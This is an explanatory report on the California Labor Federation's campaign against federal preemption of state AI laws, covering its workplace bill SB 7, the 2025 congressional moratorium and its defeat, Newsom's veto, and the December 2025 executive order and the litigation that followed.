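# The California Labor Federation's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

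## The federation, its AI bills and what preemption would take away

The California Labor Federation is the statewide body of the AFL-CIO, the national federation of US labor unions. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. The California federation wants states to keep that power because it pursues its demands about AI at work through bills in the California Legislature, which a federal law could override.

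The federation's formal name is now the California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO, though the older name is still common. In 2025 Senator McNerney's office said it had more than 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members. The affiliated unions bargain with employers, while the federation does their shared political work, much of it by sponsoring bills. In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is the outside organization that proposes and lobbies for it, and its author is the legislator who introduces it and steers it through committee. The federation also donated more than $2.1 million to state legislators in 2024, according to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*, a republished CalMatters report.

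Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, knows the legislative process firsthand. After running the San Diego-Imperial Counties Labor Council, she served in the Assembly, the lower house, from 2013 to 2022. *Lorena Gonzalez*, a biography by the healthcare union NUHW, credits her with AB 5, the law that aimed to turn many gig workers from contractors into employees. She also chaired the Appropriations Committee, which can quietly kill any bill that costs money. In early 2022 she gave up that post and her seat to lead the federation. A Los Angeles Times column, *Lorena Gonzalez is a foul-mouthed Latina troublemaker. That’s good for California workers* (2022), attributed the move partly to redistricting and partly to temperament. She was still president in August 2026.

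### How federal law displaces state law

Under preemption, federal law displaces state or local law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts federal law above conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly bars states from acting. It is implied when courts infer the same result from a statute's structure and purpose. Courts may find that federal rules fill a whole field, as with nuclear safety, that a state law obstructs Congress's goals, or that nobody could obey both laws at once. The Supreme Court's standard example of the last is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on those with less than 8%.

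A labor federation cares most about whether a federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, while California required $16.50 in 2025. A ceiling bars states from going further. Federal meat inspection law, for example, forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own. The Supreme Court relied on those words to strike down California rules for slaughterhouses, even though the businesses could have complied with both sets of rules. Congress can also write a savings clause, which lists kinds of state law that remain in force.

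Much therefore depends on the wording of the federal law. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional power to protect health, safety and welfare. But the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly, and since 2016 several federal appeals courts have stopped using it where a statute expressly preempts state law. A state could not count on the presumption to save its AI laws from a clearly worded federal ban.

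Congress can preempt state law, and so can a federal agency using authority that Congress has given it, but a president cannot do so alone. The Brennan Center pointed out in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that when the Justice Department sues a state over its AI law, it must rely on a federal statute or the Constitution, not on the executive order of December 2025. The Brennan Center is a liberal legal institute and a critic of the order, but the principle is widely accepted. A writer in Tech Policy Press also argued that the Federal Communications Commission could not impose a disclosure standard on AI companies, because its authority covers particular kinds of communications providers. A bill in Congress therefore threatened the federation more than any executive order could.

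### SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act"

The federation's main AI bill in spring 2025 was SB 7, by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Stockton and former congressman. It covered automated decision systems, meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations replace or assist human decisions about people. The bill excluded spam filters, calculators and databases.

The version of *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) that went before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April covered the use of automated decision systems in almost every decision an employer makes about a worker, including pay, schedules, promotion, productivity targets and dismissal. It applied to public and private employers and protected independent contractors as well as employees. An employer would have had to give written notice 30 days before introducing such a system, and a second notice whenever it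 used one to make a decision about a particular worker.

The bill was stricter about hiring, promotion, discipline and termination, where the employer could not rely primarily on the software. A human reviewer had to investigate independently and gather supporting evidence, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or the worker's own output. The worker then had 30 days to appeal to a different reviewer, who could overturn the decision, and the employer had 14 business days to answer.

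The bill also banned some uses of these systems. Employers could not use them to get around labor or civil rights law, to single out workers who exercised their legal rights, or to infer such things as immigration status, health or political beliefs. They could not base decisions only or mainly on customer ratings, and could use data about an individual to set pay only in narrow circumstances. The broadest ban covered "predictive behavior analysis", meaning any tool that predicts or infers a worker's behavior, beliefs, intentions, personality or emotional state. The committee's staff conceded that this ban probably covered many products already on the market. As an example of such products, the federation told the committee about Teramind, a company whose software could flag a worker as a fraud risk because of debts or spending habits.

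In an October 2025 letter posted by the digital rights group EFF (2025), Gonzalez and 36 other signatories cited a national survey on the practices behind the bill. In the survey, 60% of managers used generative AI for decisions such as raises, promotions and terminations, and a fifth of managers let the software decide with no human input. The letter does not name the survey, so those figures deserve some caution. Its more concrete examples are Amazon Flex drivers who reported losing their work because of traffic jams or locked apartment complexes, and nurses whom staffing apps had "deactivated", or cut off from further shifts, after they missed a shift through illness.

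The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, with TechNet, a technology lobby group, and associations of hospitals, grocers, retailers and landlords. Uber later joined, as did associations of California counties, which are large employers. Many of their objections were practical. The Chamber's coalition gave the example of a company with one or two human resources staff and 100 applicants for a single job. It said the company would have to send 100 notices before the decision and 99 after it, then face appeals over a job it had already filled. The American Staffing Association said it would be impossible to warn everyone whose résumé a search might include.

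McNerney made concessions on hiring that spring and on much else over the summer. The changes appear in the enrolled text (California Legislature, *SB 7*, 2025) and in an account of the amendments (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 7*, 2025).

| | Bill as heard in April 2025 | Bill sent to the governor in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that call for human review | Hiring, promotion, discipline, termination | Discipline, termination, deactivation |
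| Reliance on the software | Never the primary basis | Never the sole basis; a human must review if it is the primary one |
| Predicting behavior or emotions | Banned | No general ban; employers still may not infer a protected status or target workers for using their rights |
| Appeal to a second reviewer | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits by workers | Yes | No; the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce |
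| Civil penalty | $500 per violation | $500 flat |

The final text also let a union waive the law in a collective bargaining agreement if the agreement protected workers from management by algorithm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed this narrower bill in October 2025, and by June 2026 the Senate had passed a revived version, SB 947, as Marr (2026) reported in *California Workplace AI Bills Make the Short List*.

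The other two bills in the federation's AI program that session were about surveillance. AB 1221 would have required employers to disclose their monitoring tools and banned facial, gait and emotion recognition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1221 (Bryan)* (2025). AB 1331 was narrower. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, in *AB 1331* (2025), summarized it mainly as a ban on monitoring workers in off-duty areas, such as designated break areas.

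### Why a state body took up a federal question

None of these bills was law in spring 2025. The ten-year moratorium then before Congress would have taken away the federation's chance to pass them and have them enforced. SB 7 dealt entirely with automated decision systems, and Steffens and Sanders (2025) noted in *How Banning State Regulation of AI Harms Workers* that both the House and Senate versions of the moratorium defined AI broadly enough to include them.

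The moratorium would have restricted state AI laws without giving workers any new federal protections in exchange. General federal law against discrimination applies to a decision whether or not software made it, but Congress had passed no statute on AI at work.

Labor also had better prospects in Sacramento than in Washington. Republicans controlled Congress, while Democrats, many of them with union support, held large majorities in both houses of the California Legislature. The state Senate first passed SB 7 by 26 votes to 10. The federation could at least get a bill to the governor's desk, although SB 7 was cut back before it got there and Newsom vetoed it.

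The federation also wanted AI laws in other states, which a federal ceiling would have blocked along with California's. McNerney's office said SB 7 would be the first law of its kind in the nation if it passed, and Gonzalez wanted other states to follow. In July 2025 the AFL-CIO set up a national task force on AI with her as co-chair. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, a reprinted Washington Post report, the task force planned to draft model bills for other states, based partly on California's. Gonzalez told the Post that once the moratorium was gone, the urgent question became "How do we prepare other states to move forward".

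### The case for one national rule, and labor's reply

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling the same software nationwide would have to follow up to 50 changing sets of rules. Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument against Gonzalez and the federation by name in *California's AI Fight Has National Implications*. He concluded that the sooner Congress took over, the better for the industry, the economy and consumers. He offered AB 5 as a warning about union-backed laws, since the Legislature later had to exempt more than 100 industries from it. Employers' lawyers had similar worries about SB 7. Morse (2025), in *Congress just backed off an AI regulation moratorium*, quoted one who feared conflicting directions from the states and another who expected small firms to learn what the law required only by being sued.

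Some of the cost argument has nothing to do with differences between states. CalChamber reported in *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025) that a study for a foundation affiliated with the Chamber found SB 7 would force an unprecedented expansion of human resources staff, even if only 2% of workers asked to see their data. The Chamber was the bill's chief opponent, and the study predates the amendments of June 19 and later. If the study is right, it counts against SB 7 as a policy, and equally against the same rule from Congress.

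Another objection to state AI laws rests on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long read that power as a limit on state laws that burden such trade. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Governing magazine that when one state regulates how companies train, evaluate and deploy their models, it effectively sets the rule for the whole country, because companies cannot afford a separate product for each state. He believes no state has the authority to act as if it were Congress. This is a serious argument against state laws on building AI models. It is weaker against SB 7, which regulated how employers treat their workers. States have always regulated that, and national companies already operate under differing state laws on it.

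The same goes for the argument about competition with China. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the White House reasoned in December 2025 that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies and harm the innovation that global leadership in AI requires. President Trump had said the month before that, without a single federal standard, China would easily catch up. Rules that slow the training or release of advanced models could plausibly affect that competition, but it is harder to see how reviewing a warehouse worker's dismissal would.

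Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed technology policy group, objected to the whole labor program. He told the Post that progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, as happened to elevator operators and gas station attendants. He said the AFL-CIO's attempts to limit productivity gains from AI would "only lead to slower wage and economic growth". He thought unions should instead press Congress for better programs for displaced workers.

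Labor responds to the demand for uniformity by saying that it also wants national rules, but as a minimum that states can exceed. In June 2025, Sara Steffens of the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and Samantha Sanders of the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-aligned think tank, wrote that Congress has a responsibility to adopt federal standards and that, ideally, workers would control how employers use AI through union contracts. Until Congress acts, they argued, states have to be free to do so, and what they learn can inform the federal law. Otherwise, they warned, employers could keep using algorithms to find the lowest pay each worker will accept, and no state could even investigate.

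The two sides mostly address different questions about growth. Gonzalez compared AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many unions blame for the loss of manufacturing jobs to Mexico. Her complaint was about who bears the losses, and it could be valid even if Atkinson is right about average wages. Seth Harris, a former acting labor secretary, told the Post that it was reasonable to try to reduce the risks to workers, although AI's effect on jobs remained very uncertain. Neither he nor Atkinson offered an estimate. Atkinson's objection does not fit SB 7 well, since the bill would not have stopped employers from replacing workers with software. It applies better to a Massachusetts bill, supported by a Teamsters local, that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car.

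## The ten-year moratorium and its defeat, May to July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the package, including the moratorium, on May 14. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *House Budget Reconciliation Package Passes by One Vote* (2025).

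Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who proposed a narrower preemption bill in 2026, defended the provision in committee. According to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban*, he said that regulating AI was Congress's job, that Congress needed to "get its act together", and that nobody wanted the ban to last the full ten years. But the House text did not require Congress to pass anything during those ten years.

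### What the House text would have done to SB 7

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201. In the version published by the U.S. Congress, the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred states and local governments from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

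The ban applied to enforcement, so California could still have passed SB 7, the federation's bill on automated management, but the Labor Commissioner could not have enforced it until 2035. The text left some doubt about whether the ban also covered lawsuits by workers, which SB 7 still allowed at that stage. An employer would probably have argued that it did, because a state court enforces a state law when it rules for the worker.

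The systems SB 7 regulated clearly fell within the House definition, which covered software that used AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a simplified output, such as a score, that would replace human decisions or materially influence them. SB 7's definition used much of the same wording, which was already in California's Government Code. The state might have argued that software an employer built for its own use had never entered interstate commerce, but that argument would not have applied to products sold nationally, such as the fraud-risk software the federation had complained about.

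The House text had two exceptions. To qualify for the first, a law had to meet three conditions at once:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and procurement so that people could adopt AI more easily.
- It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, including rules on data handling, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposed them or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
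- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost and no different from those for comparable systems.

SB 7 failed the first condition because its purpose was to restrict how employers used the software. It failed the second because its duties applied only to automated systems. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version required employers to give notice of these systems, keep a list of them, and let workers see and correct their data. An employer who relied on a supervisor's handwritten notes had no equivalent obligations.

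The second exception preserved any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. The committee listed only civil remedies for SB 7, such as damages and court orders. Legislators could in theory have exempted the bill by making violations a crime, but employers already thought it too harsh. The AFL-CIO criticized this exception in its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, sent to House members in May. Jody Calemine, its director of government affairs, wrote that states would have to criminalize every problem they wanted to address, leaving ordinary people without rights they could enforce themselves.

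So neither exception would have saved SB 7 as written. General laws against discrimination had a better chance of surviving because they do not single out AI, but opponents of the moratorium warned that regulators would struggle to enforce those laws if states could not make companies disclose how their systems worked.

### The Senate versions and the vote

In the Senate, the provision had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which keeps policy changes unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, doubted that it could. Ted Cruz, also a Texas Republican and the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His first version would have barred states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband program, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. A revised version in late June applied only to a new $500 million fund for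 AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, ruled on June 27 that the narrower version could stay, according to News From The States.

This was a real change for the federation because California could have turned down the money and gone on enforcing its AI laws, including SB 7 if it passed. The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake, and opponents warned that states could still lose their share of the full $42 billion. The Economic Policy Institute pointed out that all 50 states relied on the broadband program. Axios (2025) judged that tying the ban to broadband had backfired on Cruz.

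Cruz still needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and the party's loudest critic of the moratorium. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On Sunday, June 29, the two agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Axios reported that Blackburn was pleased the new text would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

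Even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published *The AI Moratorium* (2025). They argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because almost all of its burden fell on AI companies. They also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, which would leave judges to decide what counted as disproportionate.

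SB 7 would have fared worse than the ELVIS Act under the compromise, because its subject was not on the list of exemptions and it applied only to automated systems. For a state that accepted the money, the compromise would have shortened the wait to enforce such a law from ten years to five, with little other benefit.

The agreement lasted about a day before Blackburn withdrew on Monday, saying that the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Tech Policy Press. She joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1. Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

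### What the federation and other unions did

In *STOP the Ban on Regulating AI!*, Gonzalez, the federation's president, told readers to phone their senators and ask them to vote against the budget bill if it contained the moratorium. She named SB 7 as an example of the laws Congress would ban, and objected to California being barred from regulating AI for a decade "at the whim of Big Tech billionaires". Teamsters Local 572 in Carson, California, carried the message on its website while the bill was in the Senate.

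Her message simplified both measures. She wrote that the budget bill would stop states from passing AI laws, but the House text would have stopped them from enforcing such laws. She also presented SB 7 as a safeguard against robots replacing workers, which it was not. Still, the message shows that she saw the federal provision as a threat to the federation's own bill.

She signed it with her name alone and did not mention the federation. There is no known press release from the federation about the moratorium, or any known letter from it to Congress or California's delegation. The phone calls she asked for may have had little effect on the vote, since both of California's senators were Democrats and their party was already united against the provision.

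The federation did not sign a May 19 letter to Congress from roughly 140 organizations, which the National Consumer Law Center published as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included SEIU California, the California Nurses Association, the California School Employees Association and the UFCW Western States Council, which represents grocery and other retail workers. All four supported SB 7, as did at least ten other signatories. The federation's absence is weak evidence of its priorities, because the national AFL-CIO did not sign either, even though it was lobbying hard against the moratorium in its own name.

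The AFL-CIO wrote to the House in May on behalf of 63 affiliated unions and 15 million workers. Its examples included nurses whose schedules and patient assignments came from secret algorithms, and warehouse workers whose employers monitored them even in bathrooms. On June 18 the AFL-CIO wrote to senators with other national unions. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* put the number of unions at 29, and an AFL-CIO release put it at 32. The final letter, as posted by the AFL-CIO (2025), has 32 signatories besides the AFL-CIO. The list of 29 omits Actors' Equity, the Communications Workers of America and the Iron Workers. No state federation signed, so the California Labor Federation's absence was not unusual.

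The Stand (2025), the news site of the Washington State Labor Council, asked readers to use an AFL-CIO form to call their senators about the moratorium. The Teamsters were outside the AFL-CIO, but their California political council co-sponsored SB 7. Their national president, Sean O'Brien, tried to reach conservatives with a Fox News column, *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech* (2025), which blamed the moratorium on lobbying by companies already using AI to eliminate jobs.

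The AFL-CIO opposed Blackburn and Cruz's compromise within a day of its announcement. In a June 30 letter, Calemine (2025) urged senators to support an amendment by Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would strike the whole provision. He called the compromise "dangerously worse" in one respect, despite its shorter term. He argued that the burden test could block even long-standing common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for wrongs such as fraud and negligence.

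Supporters of the compromise read it differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that general laws and common-law remedies stayed exempt and that the new text only added a few examples. Arnold and Bullock were closer to the AFL-CIO's reading. They thought the burden test applied to everything on the list of exemptions, though they considered common law less likely than the ELVIS Act to fail it. Calemine had found a real weakness in the drafting, but he stated its consequences with more certainty than the text justified.

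The San Francisco-based International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) wrote to senators the same day. Its president, Robert Olvera Jr. (2025), said the new version would still block every state from protecting workers against unregulated AI and automation. Writing on behalf of more than 40,000 members, he described the disruption of jobs in ports, warehouses, hospitals and hotels. The ILWU's Northern California district council also supported SB 7.

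### California officials on the same side

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, led a letter from 35 state legislators, three of them Republicans, to House leaders and California's members of Congress. The signatories included McNerney, who wrote SB 7, and the bill's two coauthors, Isaac Bryan and Sade Elhawary. Bryan also wrote AB 1221, the federation's workplace surveillance bill.

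These legislators were working with the federation on its bills, but there is no sign that it was involved in their letter. *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, the announcement from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, does not mention the federation. It lists harms to children (AI-generated abuse material, fake nude images circulating in schools, companion chatbots and violent pornography) but not automated firing. The legislators also conceded that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable and said they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk systems.

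They also argued that the moratorium was probably unconstitutional, citing *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate. The argument had some force, because the House text restrained states without setting any federal rule for companies. But in the same case the Court accepted a law barring states from regulating airline fares and routes, reasoning that it gave airlines a right to operate free of such rules. Defenders of the moratorium could have argued that it gave AI companies a similar right.

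In a June 5 letter to Senate leaders, posted by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), California's House Democrats rejected the idea that safeguards would make the country lose its lead in AI. They pointed to state laws requiring transparency about training data and the use of AI with patients. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office released its own letter to Senate leaders on June 23, according to Orrick's *California attorney general, consortium releases letter urging U.S. Senate* (2025). By CalMatters' count, the moratorium threatened 20 California AI laws already in force and 30 bills before the Legislature, so state officials had much to defend besides the federation's program.

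Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the moratorium too. His spokesperson said it endangered California's laws against AI-generated child pornography, deepfake pornography and robocall scams aimed at the elderly. Newsom wanted the state to keep its power to regulate AI, but he did not always use that power as the federation wished, and he later vetoed SB 7, which the federation supported.

The federation and these officials took the same position on the moratorium, but no joint letter, event or statement connects them. The closest thing to documented cooperation is Gonzalez's message on the Teamsters local's website.

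### Why the provision fell

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republican votes were enough to remove the moratorium. Opponents needed to persuade only a few Republicans, and many of the people pressing them were also Republicans. A majority of the party's governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against the provision (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press). Attorneys general from 37 states, 15 of them Republicans, had also raised concerns. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a rare alliance of Democrats and hardline Republicans forming before the vote.

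Republican opponents said the provision would override states' rights and let deepfakes spread. Child safety was also a prominent concern. Parents who blamed online harms for their children's deaths wrote to lawmakers. One was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued an AI chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to act.

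The moratorium had more support than the 99-to-1 vote suggests. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but an opponent, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Once Blackburn withdrew, Republicans had little reason to keep defending a lost provision. Her change of mind on June 30 reveals more about the defeat than the vote does, but there is little evidence of why she changed it. Axios reported a quick backlash against the burden test. According to StateScoop, when Politico asked Blackburn why the deal had collapsed, she offered no explanation beyond her public statement. In that statement she worried that technology companies would exploit "kids, creators,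 and conservatives", and did not mention workers or unions.

Labor was part of the pressure against the moratorium. Cantwell used the AFL-CIO's attack on the compromise in her campaign to strike the provision, and the Senate Commerce Committee published it beside criticism from child-safety groups. Cruz blamed the defeat on several parties, including a teachers union leader, Newsom and China. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told CalMatters that pressure from a wide range of groups had been decisive, citing groups from the Teamsters to the National Association of Evangelicals. His own organization had contributed to that pressure by signing the May 19 letter.

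Some of labor's concerns overlapped with those of Republicans. According to CalMatters, Republican dissenters also argued that the moratorium would endanger jobs. Unions of actors and musicians had signed the AFL-CIO's June letter, which complained that generative AI was stealing performers' likenesses, much the same grievance that had led Tennessee to pass its ELVIS Act. But no Republican senator is on record as changing position because of a union, and Blackburn had her own reasons for protecting musicians. Unions helped build the opposition and gave Cantwell arguments against the compromise, but it is impossible to tell whether the moratorium would have survived without them. Nothing connects the California federation in particular to any senator's decision.

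Trump signed the budget law on July 4 without the moratorium. The employment lawyer Guy Brenner noted that this left states free to regulate AI in hiring, firing, discipline and pay. The California Senate had passed SB 7 on June 2, according to FastDemocracy's *Employment*, while the moratorium was still before Congress. Bauer-Kahan's committee took up the bill on July 16.

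## State campaigns and the White House order, July 2025 to May 2026

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, but Congress could try again. In the meantime, labor sought AI laws in more states. Gonzalez and Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, co-chaired the AFL-CIO's new task force for its state federations. The task force planned to draft model bills and help unions deal with AI in contract negotiations, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

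Gonzalez's comparison of AI to NAFTA helps explain why she wanted rules in place early. Unions fought the trade agreement in Congress in 1993 and lost, and they could do little about the factory closures that followed.

State laws could also make preemption harder to pass. Blackburn had fought the moratorium partly to protect an existing law in her state, and each new state law would give more officials, some of them Republicans, a law to defend. But each would also add to the patchwork that companies complained about. Model bills could reduce the differences between states, but only if legislatures passed them largely unchanged, and the California legislature had just spent a summer rewriting SB 7.

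In October the AFL-CIO added a national program, the Workers First Initiative on AI, with a set of principles for legislators and employers. Lynch said that Trump and Vice President Vance had given technology executives a green light, so states and workplaces had to "draw the line between tech innovation and tech domination". Gonzalez said the program would "supercharge our task force's efforts in the states".

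### Newsom vetoes SB 7

The campaign's worst setback came that month in California, where Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13. The Legislature had passed the bill in September.

Newsom wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about unregulated AI decisions. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", and said the bill did not directly address misuse, HR Dive reported. He also called its restrictions on employers too broad. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he argued that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover some of the same issues, but he did not explain how much.

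Newsom's complaint about the notices had some basis, because employers would have owed them even if their software had never harmed anyone. His complaint that SB 7 did not address misuse is harder to accept. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that the bill would have barred employers from using the software to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion, and both are plainly misuse. Newsom was right that California already had some protections. The National Law Review noted that the state had finalized two sets of AI regulations in 2025, one under its civil rights law and the other under its privacy law.

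The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for hearing the concerns of a "broad, diverse coalition" and offered to work on a more targeted approach (CalChamber 2025).

The federation responded mainly with another bill, SB 947, which McNerney introduced in 2026. It would stop employers from making management decisions about workers based solely on an AI prediction. It no longer required employers to notify workers before using AI to decide on discipline or dismissal, a change that a CalMatters report in The Mendocino Voice (2026) called a nod to Newsom. The federation had given up the provision he criticized most specifically but kept human oversight.

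Besides SB 7, labor also lost a bill against AI-powered workplace surveillance that year, which fell short in a vote that fall, and an attempt to protect truck drivers from autonomous vehicles, which failed after two earlier vetoes by Newsom. These defeats weakened labor's position against preemption, because unions were asking Congress to leave AI at work to the states when the governor of the state with the most AI laws had just refused to sign labor's main proposal.

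### The defense bill

In November 2025 supporters of preemption tried again, this time by seeking to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets military policy. Congress passes the bill every year, so adding a measure to it can help pass one that might fail on its own.

The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on November 20 on behalf of 64 unions. Shuler called it "outrageous" that technology companies wanted to reopen the question only months after the Senate vote. She pointed out that all 50 states had introduced AI legislation or regulations and about 40 had passed legislation, often with bipartisan support. She warned that preemption would halt that work and roll back protections already in force.

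Shuler also cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. The poll is good evidence that people want regulation but weaker evidence that they oppose preemption, since someone who wants AI rules could be content for Congress to write them.

On November 26, Doris Matsui of California and nearly 80 other House Democrats sent congressional leaders a letter opposing both the defense-bill provision and an executive order that Trump was reportedly preparing. The letter, posted by Matsui's office, defended SB 53, a California law Newsom had signed in September, which requires the largest AI developers to be more open about safety. The letter's examples of harm were mostly deepfakes, scams, biased software and dangers to children. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts signed the letter and later co-wrote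 a narrower preemption bill in 2026. The two positions are compatible, because the letter's main objection was to blocking state laws without offering real federal protection in return.

The attempt failed. On December 12, Pat Garofalo said in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) that Republican leaders in Congress had not gone along with the administration's plan. *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration’s Unconstitutional Executive Order* (2025), from Rep. Foushee's office, referred to "multiple failed attempts" to ban state regulation. There is no known letter from the California Labor Federation on the defense bill, and Shuler was the only signatory of the AFL-CIO's letter.

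### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025. After failing to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress, he told federal agencies to use their existing powers to pressure the states and asked his advisers to draft a new federal law.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or that federal regulations preempted it. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force. Paretti's *President Signs Executive Order to Limit State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* says the department was to look especially for laws that made AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or forced companies to disclose information in ways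 that might violate the First Amendment.

Trump also told the Commerce Department to withhold remaining broadband funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with the order, much as Cruz had proposed in June. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, which might require a state to pass no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the one it had. The House Democrats had already objected that Congress had authorized and appropriated the broadband money for a different purpose.

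The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law preempts state rules that require changes to a model's truthful output.

Most of this applied poorly to SB 7, which regulated employers rather than the output of AI models. The bill's notice requirements were more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because a company could call them compelled speech. By dropping the advance notice requirement to please Newsom, the federation may also have given federal lawyers less to attack in SB 947.

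The plan for a new federal law was a greater danger. White House advisers had to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centers, state governments' own use of AI and other topics still to be chosen. Weintraub's *Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), a law firm's advice to California employers, pointed out that the exceptions did not include state employment laws. The exception for state governments might have protected a rule about how a state agency manages its own staff, but it would not have protected rules covering workers in a private warehouse or hospital.

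### What agencies and courts did with it

Until Congress passed such a law, the order could not cancel any state's rules. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department would have to identify a state law and refer it to the Justice Department, which would have to sue and obtain an injunction from a court. Employers had to obey the state law in the meantime, as Weintraub advised its readers.

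The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, through *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to the whole Justice Department. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026, to stop Colorado's AI Act, which required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the motion as apparently the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

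Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called the Colorado law the only state law Trump named in the order, although Paretti quoted a passage that also attacked a California disclosure law. The Justice Department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work on "onerous" laws.

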